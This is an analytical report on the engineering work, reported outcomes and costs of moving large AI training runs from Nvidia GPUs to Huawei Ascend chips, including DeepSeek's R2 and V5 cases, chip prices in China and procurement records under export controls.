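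According to Tom's Hardware's *HetCCL makes clustered Nvidia and AMD AI accelerators play nice*, most data-centre operators will probably stay with one supplier because maintenance and support are easier. The article also notes that training programs contain a lot of code tuned for a particular GPU, which a shared communication library does not replace.

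## Moving training to another supplier's system

A buyer can avoid combining two suppliers' chips by moving the whole training run to another supplier's system, usually from Nvidia's to Huawei's. Engineers must then adapt the training program from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's CANN. Huawei and some of its customers report training very large models on thousands of Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025, but failed and went back to Nvidia.

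### The work of moving from CUDA to CANN

A PyTorch program uses many operators, which are standard operations such as multiplying two matrices. Each operator needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on the chip. CANN includes kernels for the common operators, and Zuo and colleagues mention that Huawei also supplies tools and guidelines for converting CUDA code. But *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training an image-and-text model on Ascend chips, reports gaps in support for rarely used operators and third-party tools. It warns that simple adaptation is expensive and makes programs slower.

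The fastest kernels take more work because programmers tailor them to one chip. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes up about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number, far more than the memory beside the chip's arithmetic circuits can hold, so the kernel processes it in blocks called tiles. In CUDA, the programmer describes the work of many small threads, and the hardware does much of the scheduling. In Ascend C, Huawei's language for kernels, the programmer must set the tile sizes, move each tile through the chip's memory and coordinate the different circuits. According to *AgenticCANN* (2026), even small mistakes in tile boundaries or memory alignment can crash the program or prevent it from compiling.

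Engineers must also rework how they divide the model among the chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes this work for a family of models that China Telecom and Huawei trained on Ascend chips. Testing whether one plan fitted in memory took about 30 minutes, and measuring a promising plan on thousands of chips took another hour. Experts needed about seven days to find a plan for each combination of model and cluster. A planning program later cut this to half a day and found a plan about as fast as the experts' plan.

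Next, engineers check that the new system learns the same way as the old one. Liu and colleagues first compare each operator with a more precise calculation on a CPU. They then train a tiny model on one chip of each kind, and add chips and parallelism until a difference appears. In one project, the loss on the two platforms matched at first but diverged after the first backward pass. This happened because the two training frameworks differed in how they applied weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Engineers could correct this error completely, but they can't do the same for the small rounding differences between chips.

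The new hardware also fails in unfamiliar ways. Ascend chips save power by lowering their clock speed when their operations are persistently very short. The TeleChat models use many short operations to send tokens to experts, so the chips slowed down during training. Changing this setting in the firmware raised throughput by 25 to 30 per cent on 4,096 chips. Huawei employees helped write the paper, and a customer working alone might have taken much longer to find the cause.

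Moving the basic program and training the staff are mostly one-time tasks, but much of the other work recurs. *CANN Bench* (2026), a test of kernels written by AI systems, notes that each new model family brings new forms of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, and new ways of sending tokens to experts. Programmers must adapt all of these to Ascend chips, along with new number formats.

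| Task | First move | New model design | New chip generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace operators | Nearly all | New ones only | Mostly retesting |
| Write fast kernels | All that take much time | New attention and routing methods | Retuning for new memory and number formats |
| Retune parallelism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check numerical results | Every operator and the whole model | New operators and the whole model | Every operator and the whole model |
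| Learn failure patterns | Yes | Sometimes, as with the clock speed | Yes |

### DeepSeek's attempt to train R2

The *Financial Times* reported DeepSeek's failed move in August 2025, citing three unnamed people. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, which summarises the report, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek tried to train the next model, R2, on them and had persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the company still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference (running the finished model).

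The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* says the problems delayed a launch planned for May. SemiWiki's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*, a forum summary of the same report, calls them the main reason for the delay. R2 was therefore about three months late when the *Financial Times* published its story, and the newspaper expected a release within weeks.

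The sources complained of unstable chips, slower links between them and software inferior to Nvidia's. Unstable chips reduce availability, slow links reduce utilisation, and poor software can delay the start of a run or produce wrong results. In their summaries, insideHPC and The Decoder do not report which problem stopped the run, how many chips DeepSeek used or how far the run got, so it is impossible to tell whether a few more months of work would have been enough.

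Many outlets repeated the story, but they added little evidence, and the whole case still depends on three people whose names and positions are unknown. SiliconANGLE (2025) attributes the account of the visiting engineers to Reuters' sources, but the details match those in the *Financial Times* and probably came from there.

Their account is plausible because DeepSeek had fitted its software closely to Nvidia's chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes HAI-LLM, a training framework that the company's engineers wrote from scratch, and DualPipe, a pipeline schedule that lets the chips compute while data travels between experts on different servers. This software helped DeepSeek get more from its H800s, but it also left more to replace or retune on an Ascend cluster. A company with an ordinary PyTorch program would have had less to move, though probably also less experience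 in solving such problems.

The Decoder also reports that Ritwik Gupta, who studies AI at Berkeley, was more hopeful. He thought Huawei was probably having "growing pains" and would eventually catch up.

### Reported successes on Chinese chips

Huawei had already published two successful results by then. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), released in April, reports training a model of 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Careful scheduling cut the share of time that chips spent waiting in the pipeline from 30 per cent to 7 per cent. Utilisation was then about 43 per cent, and faster kernels and other changes raised it to more than 52 per cent.

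Meta's utilisation for Llama 3 was 41 to 43 per cent, so Huawei's engineers kept their chips at least as busy as Meta's. If Huawei's figures are right, a well-adapted program can use a large Ascend cluster efficiently. Utilisation is a share of each chip's own peak speed, so this does not mean that an Ascend chip is as fast as an H100.

In May the team published *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), about a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. The paper reports 30.0 per cent utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9 per cent in an earlier version on about 4,000. Throughput per chip rose from roughly 150 tokens per second to 240.

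Huawei also chose the model's shape to suit the chip. The team simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one with 61 wide layers. In the simulation, this design trained nearly 15 per cent faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers. Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic power relative to the speed of their memory and links, and wide layers make better use of that power.

Huawei's freedom to design a model for its own chips, with the people who made them, may help explain why it succeeded in the same months in which DeepSeek reportedly failed. DeepSeek was moving from a system it had built around Nvidia's chips. Selective publication may also explain the contrast. Huawei sells Ascend systems and has good reason to publish its successful runs but not its failed ones, so its papers give little idea of how often a run on Ascend chips goes wrong.

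China Telecom's TeleChat3 models are better evidence that a customer can do the same, although Huawei also worked on them. Liu and colleagues report training the largest, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. They describe the utilisation as high but give no percentage. China Telecom has released the models, so outsiders can test their quality, but they can't use them to verify which chips were used in training.

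Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, used more varied hardware. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by its Ling team, reports that the company trained Ling-Plus, a 290-billion-parameter model, on 9 trillion tokens with five types of chip, and that cheaper chips cut computing costs by about 20 per cent. The paper's introduction lists the chips' specifications but not their names or numbers. Three of the five match Nvidia's A100, H100 and H20 or their close variants. Ant therefore seems to have moved training between Nvidia and other chips rather than replacing Nvidia altogether.

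The Ling team had serious trouble moving training between platforms. It first confirmed that the basic operations agreed across platforms, but the loss still diverged once large-scale training began. The engineers then compared every part of the model, in both the forward and the backward pass, and found errors in tensor parallelism, communication and the router, which assigns tokens to experts. Each error looked negligible in a short test but affected the result after many steps. This supports the doubts about 300-step tests of mixed clusters, since the same kind of error can go unnoticed in a move between uniform clusters.

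After the repairs, Ling-Plus scored almost the same on two of the chip types. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 82.3 per cent on one and 82.5 per cent on the other. The largest gap was on a mathematics competition, where it scored 33 per cent and 27 per cent, a difference of only two questions out of 30.

Ant continued to use Nvidia chips after this. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), its paper on the later Ling 2.0 models, describes Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H20, as the standard hardware and other chips as an occasional need. For one of these models, the average difference in loss between Hopper and other chips stayed within one-thousandth. The differences were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so some may have cancelled out in the average.

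Zhipu's claim is harder to assess. TechCentral.ie reports that in January 2026 the company presented an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. An image generator is usually much smaller than a flagship language model, so this success is weak evidence of how a training run on 10,000 chips would go.

| Model | Who makes the claim | Parameters | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
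| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend | 43%, then over 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | 18.9%, then 30.0% |
| TeleChat3, largest | China Telecom and Huawei | 1.1 trillion | 8,192 Ascend | "High", no percentage |
| Ling-Plus | Ant Group | 290 billion | Five unnamed types | – |
| Image generator | Zhipu | – | Huawei, number unknown | – |

All five claims come from companies that made the model or the chips. Together they are still good evidence that Ascend clusters can complete long training runs, because several teams describe specific faults and repairs that they are unlikely to have invented. The claims are much weaker evidence of how long the move took, since most cover the speed after tuning but not the months of work before it.

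### What DeepSeek used Ascend chips for in V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026, and news reports disagreed about the hardware used to train them. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concluded that the company had still used Nvidia chips. Gizchina noted that DeepSeek had not disclosed the training hardware. TechCentral.ie mentioned reports that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, but Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

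Much of the confusion probably comes from treating pre-training, post-training and inference as the same kind of work. Pre-training builds a model from scratch and can occupy thousands of chips for months. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adjusts the base model with far less data. Inference runs only the forward pass, with no gradients to calculate or sum, so it is much easier to move to another chip.

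The clearest evidence linking V4 to Ascend chips concerns inference. The Information (2026) reported before the launch that the model would be able to run on Huawei's latest chips, and Huawei then announced that its whole range of Ascend supernodes supported it. According to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report also states that the company had verified its method of spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. DeepSeek could have done this without carrying out the final training run on both. It probably used Nvidia chips for most or all of V4's pre-training, but it has not confirmed this.

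Other engineers have since post-trained V4 on Ascend chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, relays the Shenzhen government's claim that engineers adjusted all the parameters of V4-Pro, the larger version, on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, probably describes the same project. The team started with a public training recipe that reached only 11.67 per cent utilisation, and raised this to 34.22 per cent with new parallelism, better use of the servers' CPUs and rewritten kernels.

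Training on Ascend chips is a more demanding test than inference, because every step includes a backward pass and an update of 1.6 trillion parameters. But one stage of this work used only about 10,000 high-quality examples, while pre-training uses trillions of tokens. The result shows that V4's training software can work on Ascend chips, but not that a much larger cluster would run for months without the stability problems DeepSeek reportedly had with R2.

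### Reports that V5 is training on Ascend chips

DeepSeek's V5 model may provide that test. On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily* reported that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says the newspaper cited several industry sources. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) says the plan covers pre-training, and that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend chips mainly for inference. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip and 2027 as the date for the move to full training.

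Later in November, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Hindustan Times cited people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. The two accounts can both be true if early runs began in 2026 and the main run will continue into 2027. The *Journal*'s sources also spoke of training the model "mainly" on Huawei's hardware, so some stages may have used Nvidia chips.

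Like the R2 story, these reports have the weakness of relying on unnamed sources. They also describe a run still in progress, as R2 once was on Ascend chips. Alibaba has made a comparable claim openly. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training the next generation of its Qwen models on in-house chips.

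Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at speeds close to those of leading Western developers. If V5 is late, the cause could be a shortage of computing power rather than problems with the move. Huawei may need more than a year to fill DeepSeek's chip order, and the *Journal* reports that DeepSeek limited its chatbot in November to free computing power for training. To tell the two causes apart, outsiders would need to know how many chips had arrived and how well they were working.

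### Whether the cost of moving lasts

Published results suggest that moving is more than a one-time delay, because later models started well below the utilisation that engineers had reached on an earlier one. Huawei reported utilisation of more than 52 per cent for Pangu Ultra in April 2025, but its mixture-of-experts model in May had started from 18.9 per cent. More than a year later, the public recipe for V4-Pro began at 11.67 per cent.

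The comparison is rough because the teams, chips and models differed. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to have lower utilisation than dense ones on any hardware, and Huawei may have had better recipes than the public one. But *SLAI T-Rex* gives a more direct reason to expect repeated work. On V4-Pro, the long-established kernels for matrix multiplication kept their circuits busy more than 90 per cent of the time. The kernels for the model's new sparse attention, in which each token consults only selected earlier tokens, used their arithmetic circuits less than 10 per cent of the time. They took up about a quarter of all computing time, more than matrix multiplication.

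Leaving such kernels untuned adds months to a long run. A run that takes 90 days at 34.22 per cent utilisation would take 264 days at 11.67 per cent. A team that spent 60 days on tuning before it started would finish on day 150, and tuning would save time overall as long as it took less than 174 days. The lasting delay therefore comes mostly from engineering before each major new model, rather than from training at a third of the possible speed.

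Some of that period would be necessary on Nvidia chips too. DeepSeek did a lot of tuning for its H800s, and Lablup's engineers had to change how they divided their model on the B200 cluster. Moving to Ascend probably adds substantial work beyond this, because many more outside programmers write and share code for CUDA than for Ascend. Nobody outside these companies can reliably estimate the extra work, because published reports mostly give speeds and not engineering time.

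New tools should reduce the extra work. DeepSeek and Huawei have added Ascend support to TileLang, a kernel programming language that also supports Nvidia and AMD chips. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that they tuned it on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950 chips and that the aim is to lower the cost of changing platform. AI agents can also write and tune kernels, as one did in the V4-Pro project. *TrainBridge* (2026) uses agents to move five training programs from Nvidia GPUs to Ascend 910C chips. Its tests use at most eight chips, so they cover the work on operators and kernels but not the faults that appear only in a large cluster.

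The amount of work also depends on whether a developer commits to the new system. A developer that designs its models for Ascend from the start, as Huawei does, no longer has to convert each one from CUDA. A company that uses both suppliers' chips and wants to be able to train each new model on either must maintain two sets of kernels, two parallelism plans and two sets of numerical checks, so it has to repeat the conversion work for every model.

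## What mismatch adds to the cost of a cluster

Slow training, frequent stops and adapting software to a cluster all make every model trained on it more expensive. No audited accounts compare the full cost of the same training run on matched and mismatched hardware, so estimates must combine separate figures for prices, speed and power, many from anonymous traders or the companies selling the chips. Based on these figures, the high price of chips in China probably adds more to the cost of training than mismatch does.

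### Cost per unit of useful computation

The cost of useful training computation is:

cost per useful operation = (hardware + network + power + engineering) ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × availability × operating time)

Suppose two clusters have the same total cost, peak speed and operating time. Total cost covers a cluster's whole life, and operating time runs from the day it is ready to train until its owner retires it. The percentages below are assumptions.

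| | Matched cluster | Mismatched cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 28% |
| Availability | 95% | 85% |
| Share of peak delivered | 38% | 23.8% |
| Relative cost of useful computation | 1 | 1.6 |

Useful computation costs about 60 per cent more on the second cluster (38 ÷ 23.8 ≈ 1.6). Lower utilisation alone would add 43 per cent, and lower availability alone would add 12 per cent. To break even, the buyer would have to pay 37 per cent less for the second cluster.

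Real clusters can differ by more or less than this. The assumed utilisation of 28 per cent is close to the 30 per cent Huawei reported for its mixture-of-experts model, but Huawei also reported more than 52 per cent for a dense model. At that utilisation, the second cluster would deliver 44 per cent of its peak and be the cheaper of the two. The availability figure is more of a guess, because published tests of mixed clusters are too short to measure availability.

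The model's design can change utilisation just as much. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), average utilisation fell from 35.7 per cent with one expert to 22.0 per cent with 32. Among runs matched by model size, languages and length of training, those with 32 experts typically took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as those with one. Comparing the utilisation of two clusters is therefore a poor way to judge their hardware unless both train the same model.

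### What the chips cost in China

Huawei's chips were once about as good value as Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the Ascend 910B had about a third of the H100's speed at about a third of its price. But by mid-2025, Huawei's later Ascend 910C offered less than half as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's B200.

Prices then rose. *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a September 2026 Reuters report in Mint, puts the newer Ascend 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan per card, 20 to 50 per cent above quotes two months earlier. The price of the older 910C had risen from about 90,000 to more than 110,000 yuan since January. The 950DT now costs about as much as a B200, according to *Huawei-Aktie*, a German article that cites Bloomberg.

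Export controls contributed to this increase. Since the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, Chinese chip makers have bought more of it on the grey market, often at several times the price elsewhere. Buyers of Ascend chips pay for this more expensive memory even if their software runs perfectly on the chips.

Smuggled Nvidia servers have become far more expensive still. The 2025 figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, those for the following winter and spring from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, and those for the most recent months from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

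| Date | Server with eight chips | Price in China | Compared with the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | About 1.5 times |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan | About 1.1 times |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan | About 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | B300 | More than 8 million yuan | About 2 times |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | 22 million yuan | 2.5 to 6 times |

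The last range is wide because the sources disagree about the American price. Freedom Bunker uses listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gives a markup of five to six times, based on an American price of $500,000 to $600,000. The Chinese prices are also only asking prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that many people advertising the servers may be middlemen or scammers.

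These prices allow an estimate of how much of the extra cost comes from mismatch. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the Ascend 950DT at 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion operations per second) on 8-bit numbers and the B300 at 10. The B300 figure appears to assume that the chip can skip half the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero, which is rarely possible in training. Without that assumption, it would be about 5 petaflops. Forty Ascend cards would then match the peak speed of one B300 server. If they lost as large a share of their speed as the mismatched cluster in the example, the buyer would need 64.

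| Purchase | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One B300 server at the US price of $550,000 | 3.7 million yuan |
| 40 Ascend 950DT cards, for equal peak speed | 10 million yuan |
| 64 Ascend 950DT cards, for equal useful speed | 16 million yuan |
| One B300 server in China, December 2026 | 22 million yuan |

The Ascend buyer pays about 4.3 times as much as a buyer in the United States. The price of peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.7 and the assumed mismatch for a factor of 1.6. The real gap is larger, because the Ascend prices cover only the cards, while the Nvidia prices include the rest of the server.

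The price comparison with a smuggled server depends on the month. At 22 million yuan, the B300 server costs 6 million more than the 64 cards. That difference leaves some money for Huawei's servers, network and software work. A few months earlier, the Nvidia server cost about 15 million and would have been cheaper. Smuggled servers also come without Nvidia's support, so a fault could keep one out of use for longer.

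### CloudMatrix 384 and its Nvidia rivals

A supplier with slower chips can still build a fast system by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Peak speed per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 0.3 |
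| Power | About 560 kW | About 144 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.3 |

The speeds and Huawei's power consumption come from heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Nvidia's power consumption follows from the ratio of 3.9 that Wccftech reports. TrendForce also gives a factor of 2.3 for power per operation, while Patel and colleagues put it at 2.6.

A cluster with more chips needs more supporting equipment, all of which costs money, uses power and can fail. CloudMatrix occupies 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that it uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia connects the chips within its rack with copper cable, which needs no transceivers. Zuo and colleagues write that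 each of Huawei's 48 servers also contains four ordinary processors and seven switch chips, for a total of 192 processors and 336 switch chips, not counting the four network racks.

The peak speeds are uncertain. The simulator in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses 230 petaflops for CloudMatrix and 162 for the NVL72, which reduces Huawei's advantage from 67 to 42 per cent. Its figure for each Ascend chip, 600 trillion operations per second, is close to the 593 trillion that Blablová and Rahman derive from DeepSeek's tests. A lower peak rating raises the calculated utilisation but does not change the cost of the finished model. A buyer can avoid this uncertainty by measuring how many tokens per second each system processes on the same model.

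Huawei's 2026 system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger. It has up to 8,192 chips in about 160 cabinets, covers nearly 1,000 square metres, and peaks at 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) on 8-bit numbers, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*. Jin (2026), in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, describes a version with 1,024 chips and 1 exaflop, and relays Huawei's claim that the system is 6.7 times as fast as Nvidia's NVL144.

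That claim can only apply to the larger version. The NVL144 contains 72 of Nvidia's R200 chips, each made of two pieces of silicon. Tom's Hardware lists the R200 at 17.5 petaflops, which puts the rack at about 1.3 exaflops, more than Huawei's smaller version with 1,024 chips. Matching one R200's peak takes about 17 or 18 Ascend 950s. Huawei plans to double the speed per chip in 2027 with the Ascend 960, which would roughly halve that number. Tom's Hardware expects the Atlas 950 to use a great deal of power because it has so many chips, but gives no figure.

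### Cheap power and subsidies

Cheap electricity helps the less efficient system, but probably not enough to cancel a 60 per cent difference in cost. At an assumed price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a CloudMatrix system running all year would use about 2.5 million yuan of electricity, about 1.4 million more than Nvidia systems with the same peak speed. The system's 384 Ascend boards cost about 42 million yuan at 110,000 yuan each, and four years of electricity would add about 10 million.

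Free electricity would therefore cut the cost of chips and power by about 19 per cent, about half of the 37 per cent cut that the mismatched cluster needs to break even. The saving would be a smaller share of total cost, which also includes the network and engineering. Including cooling would raise the electricity bill, and therefore the saving, somewhat.

The amount of power available can matter more than its price. A 100-megawatt site could supply about 178 CloudMatrix systems, with a combined peak of 54 exaflops, or nearly 700 NVL72 racks, with a combined peak of 125 exaflops. According to Semafor, Nvidia's chief executive argues that China has enough green energy for its AI companies to use larger numbers of less efficient chips. This is reasonable where the grid has spare capacity and the chips are available, but Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for its Chinese customers.

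Subsidies can change a buyer's decision without reducing the resources that a cluster uses. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, reportedly gets fewer than half of its advanced chips to work, compared with 90 per cent at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Blablová and Rahman say that SMIC needs state support to bear the cost. If taxpayers covered 37 per cent of the mismatched cluster's total cost, the buyer in the example would pay the same for useful computation on either system. There is no audited figure for how much state support lowers the price of an Ascend chip.

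The total price of a project rarely shows how much mismatch added to its cost either. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a new Ascend cluster in the southern city of Shantou cost 1 billion yuan, but doesn't give the number of chips. At 250,000 yuan each, 4,000 cards would use up the whole budget, so the cluster must have fewer unless Huawei gave a discount.

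### Engineers and idle chips

Engineering is the hardest cost to estimate. Huawei has sent teams to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their programs from CUDA to CANN, according to Blablová and Rahman. The customers may pay for this help through the price of the chips, or Huawei may bear the cost to win business. In either case, the cost would not appear as a separate item in a customer's budget.

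Relative to spending on chips, this cost is larger for small buyers. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that 50 engineers spend a year on the move, at 1 million yuan each. Their pay would equal 2 per cent of the 2.5 billion yuan that a buyer of 10,000 Ascend 950DTs spends on chips, but 40 per cent of what a buyer of 500 spends. Small companies therefore have more reason to stay with one supplier, or to rent a cluster on which someone else has already done the work.

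Idle chips can cost a large buyer more than the engineers do. If 10,000 chips have a useful life of four years and sit idle for 60 days until the software works, the buyer loses 4 per cent of that life, worth about 100 million yuan, or twice the engineers' pay for the year. Such a buyer should have the software ready before most of the chips arrive, even if this means hiring more people.

### Ant Group's cheaper training

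The main published evidence that varied hardware can save money comes from Ant Group. *Every FLOP Counts* estimates that training Ling-Plus on 1 trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on high-performance chips and 5.08 million on a system with lower specifications, a saving of 20 per cent. TechNode (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Ant used Chinese chips from Alibaba and Huawei. In *Ant Group leverages domestic chips to cut AI training costs* (Fan, 2025), Ant says it also used Nvidia chips.

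Ant's paper lists an hourly "fair cost" for each of five unnamed chips but does not identify the cheaper system. The baseline is chip D, whose specifications match the H100 or H800. At 27.5 yuan an hour, 6.35 million yuan buys about 231,000 chip-hours. Ling-Plus uses 28.8 billion parameters for each token, so the implied utilisation is:

(6 × 28.8 billion × 1 trillion) ÷ (231,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion) ≈ 21%

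The same calculation gives the utilisation that each of the other chips would need in order to train the model for 5.08 million yuan.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour for 1,000 trillion operations per second | Utilisation implied by Ant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 7 | 18.9 | 18% |
| B | 120 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 35% |
| C | 312 | 10 | 32.1 | 30% |
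| D (baseline) | 989 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 21% |
| E | 147 | 5.64 | 38.4 | 36% |

Only chip A costs less than the baseline per unit of peak speed. Its speed is close to the Ascend 910B's, and Ant lists it as the most widely available of the five. It is therefore the most likely source of the saving, though the cheaper system may have combined several types. Chips B, C and E could have saved money only if they reached much higher utilisation than chip D.

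The baseline of 21 per cent is low but believable, since *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* measured 22 per cent for its models with the most experts. If better software had raised chip D's utilisation to just over 26 per cent, the saving would have disappeared. Some of the saving may itself come from better software, as Ant may have tuned one system more than the other, and Taipei Times (2025) describes the lower figure as the result of an "optimized approach". But with equal utilisation on both chips, chip A would still be 32 per cent cheaper than D, so Ant's estimate does not depend on an especially slow baseline.

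The saving depends more on the hourly prices. Chip D would have matched the cheaper system's cost at 22 yuan an hour instead of 27.5. Ant does not explain how it set its "fair cost", and the paper mentions a lasting shortage of high-performance chips. Export controls probably made chip D more expensive in China, so some of the saving may offset a cost that the controls created. A company that could rent H100s more cheaply might have saved nothing.

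Ant's estimate also seems to leave out the engineers who found and fixed the errors that appeared when training moved between platforms. Over all 9 trillion tokens, the saving would be about 11.4 million yuan, enough to pay 11 engineers for a year at the rate assumed above. The software would be useful for later models too, so the saving could grow. The company's unaudited figures are fair evidence that cheaper chips can lower the cost of computing, but weak evidence about the total cost. They also concern moving a run between systems, so they do not show that joining different chips in one run saves money.

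### When joining different chips saves money

Combining mismatched chips in one cluster is most likely to save money when a company owns older chips that would otherwise sit idle. The company has already paid for them, so using them costs only power, maintenance and engineering.

In a hypothetical example, a company's new cluster costs 100 million yuan a year and does 100 units of useful work. Its older chips could do another 25 units if run separately. Joining the two loses 10 per cent of their combined output, leaving 112.5 units. If the extra power and engineering cost 8 million yuan a year, each of the 12.5 added units costs 640,000 yuan, compared with 1 million yuan per unit on the new cluster alone. If joining them lost 20 per cent, the total would be 100 units, and the older chips would add nothing.

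Running the older chips separately would add all 25 units, so joining them to the new cluster makes sense only for a single run that would be too large or too slow on that cluster alone.

High resale prices weaken the case for keeping old chips. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that servers with A100s roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan. If the older chips in the example fill 100 such servers, the company could sell them for up to 60 million yuan, or 15 million a year over the next four years. Including that lost income, each added unit would cost 1.84 million yuan, so the company would do better to sell the servers and expand the new cluster. At the earlier price of about 200,000 yuan per server, each unit would have cost 1.04 million, and keeping the servers would have been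 almost equal to selling them.

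## What procurement records show about purchases and delays

Military units, universities and other public bodies in China publish many of their requests for bids and the names of the winning bidders. Researchers and journalists have searched these procurement records for restricted chips, mainly to find out whether American export controls work. The records show that Chinese buyers kept asking for Nvidia chips after each round of controls, and that some of their tenders failed. The records seldom show when a system arrived or how well it ran, and no published analysis of them measures delays caused by mismatched hardware.

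### What each document proves

A public purchase can leave four kinds of document, each of which is evidence of a different step.

| Document | What it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent | The buyer plans a purchase | Whether the buyer will ask for bids |
| Tender | The buyer wants a certain product, often by a certain date | Whether anyone can supply it |
| Award | The buyer has chosen a supplier, usually at a stated price | Whether the goods arrived |
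| Acceptance notice | The buyer has confirmed that the delivered system meets the contract | How a large training job runs, unless the contract required a test |

Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* gives an example of the earliest stage. In January 2025, the logistics department of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, announced plans to buy a server with eight H100s. The notice is good evidence that the department wanted the server, but not that it had found a seller.

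Counting tenders can overstate purchases, because a tender may not lead to one. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, published a tender document in April 2024 for 184,000 yuan of Amazon cloud computing because it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba. The institute later told Reuters that it had not made the purchase, according to Asia Financial's *China Using Microsoft, Amazon Cloud to Beat AI Chip Sanctions*.

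A contract award is stronger evidence than a tender. Lincoln Daily News' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* explains that Chinese law requires agencies buying for state bodies to check that a supplier can fulfil a tender before naming it the winner. But a supplier can pass that check and still lose its source of chips before delivery. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a company that won a contract in 2022 to supply a military unit in Guangdong with accelerators worth 780,000 yuan. The records do not show whether it fulfilled the contract.

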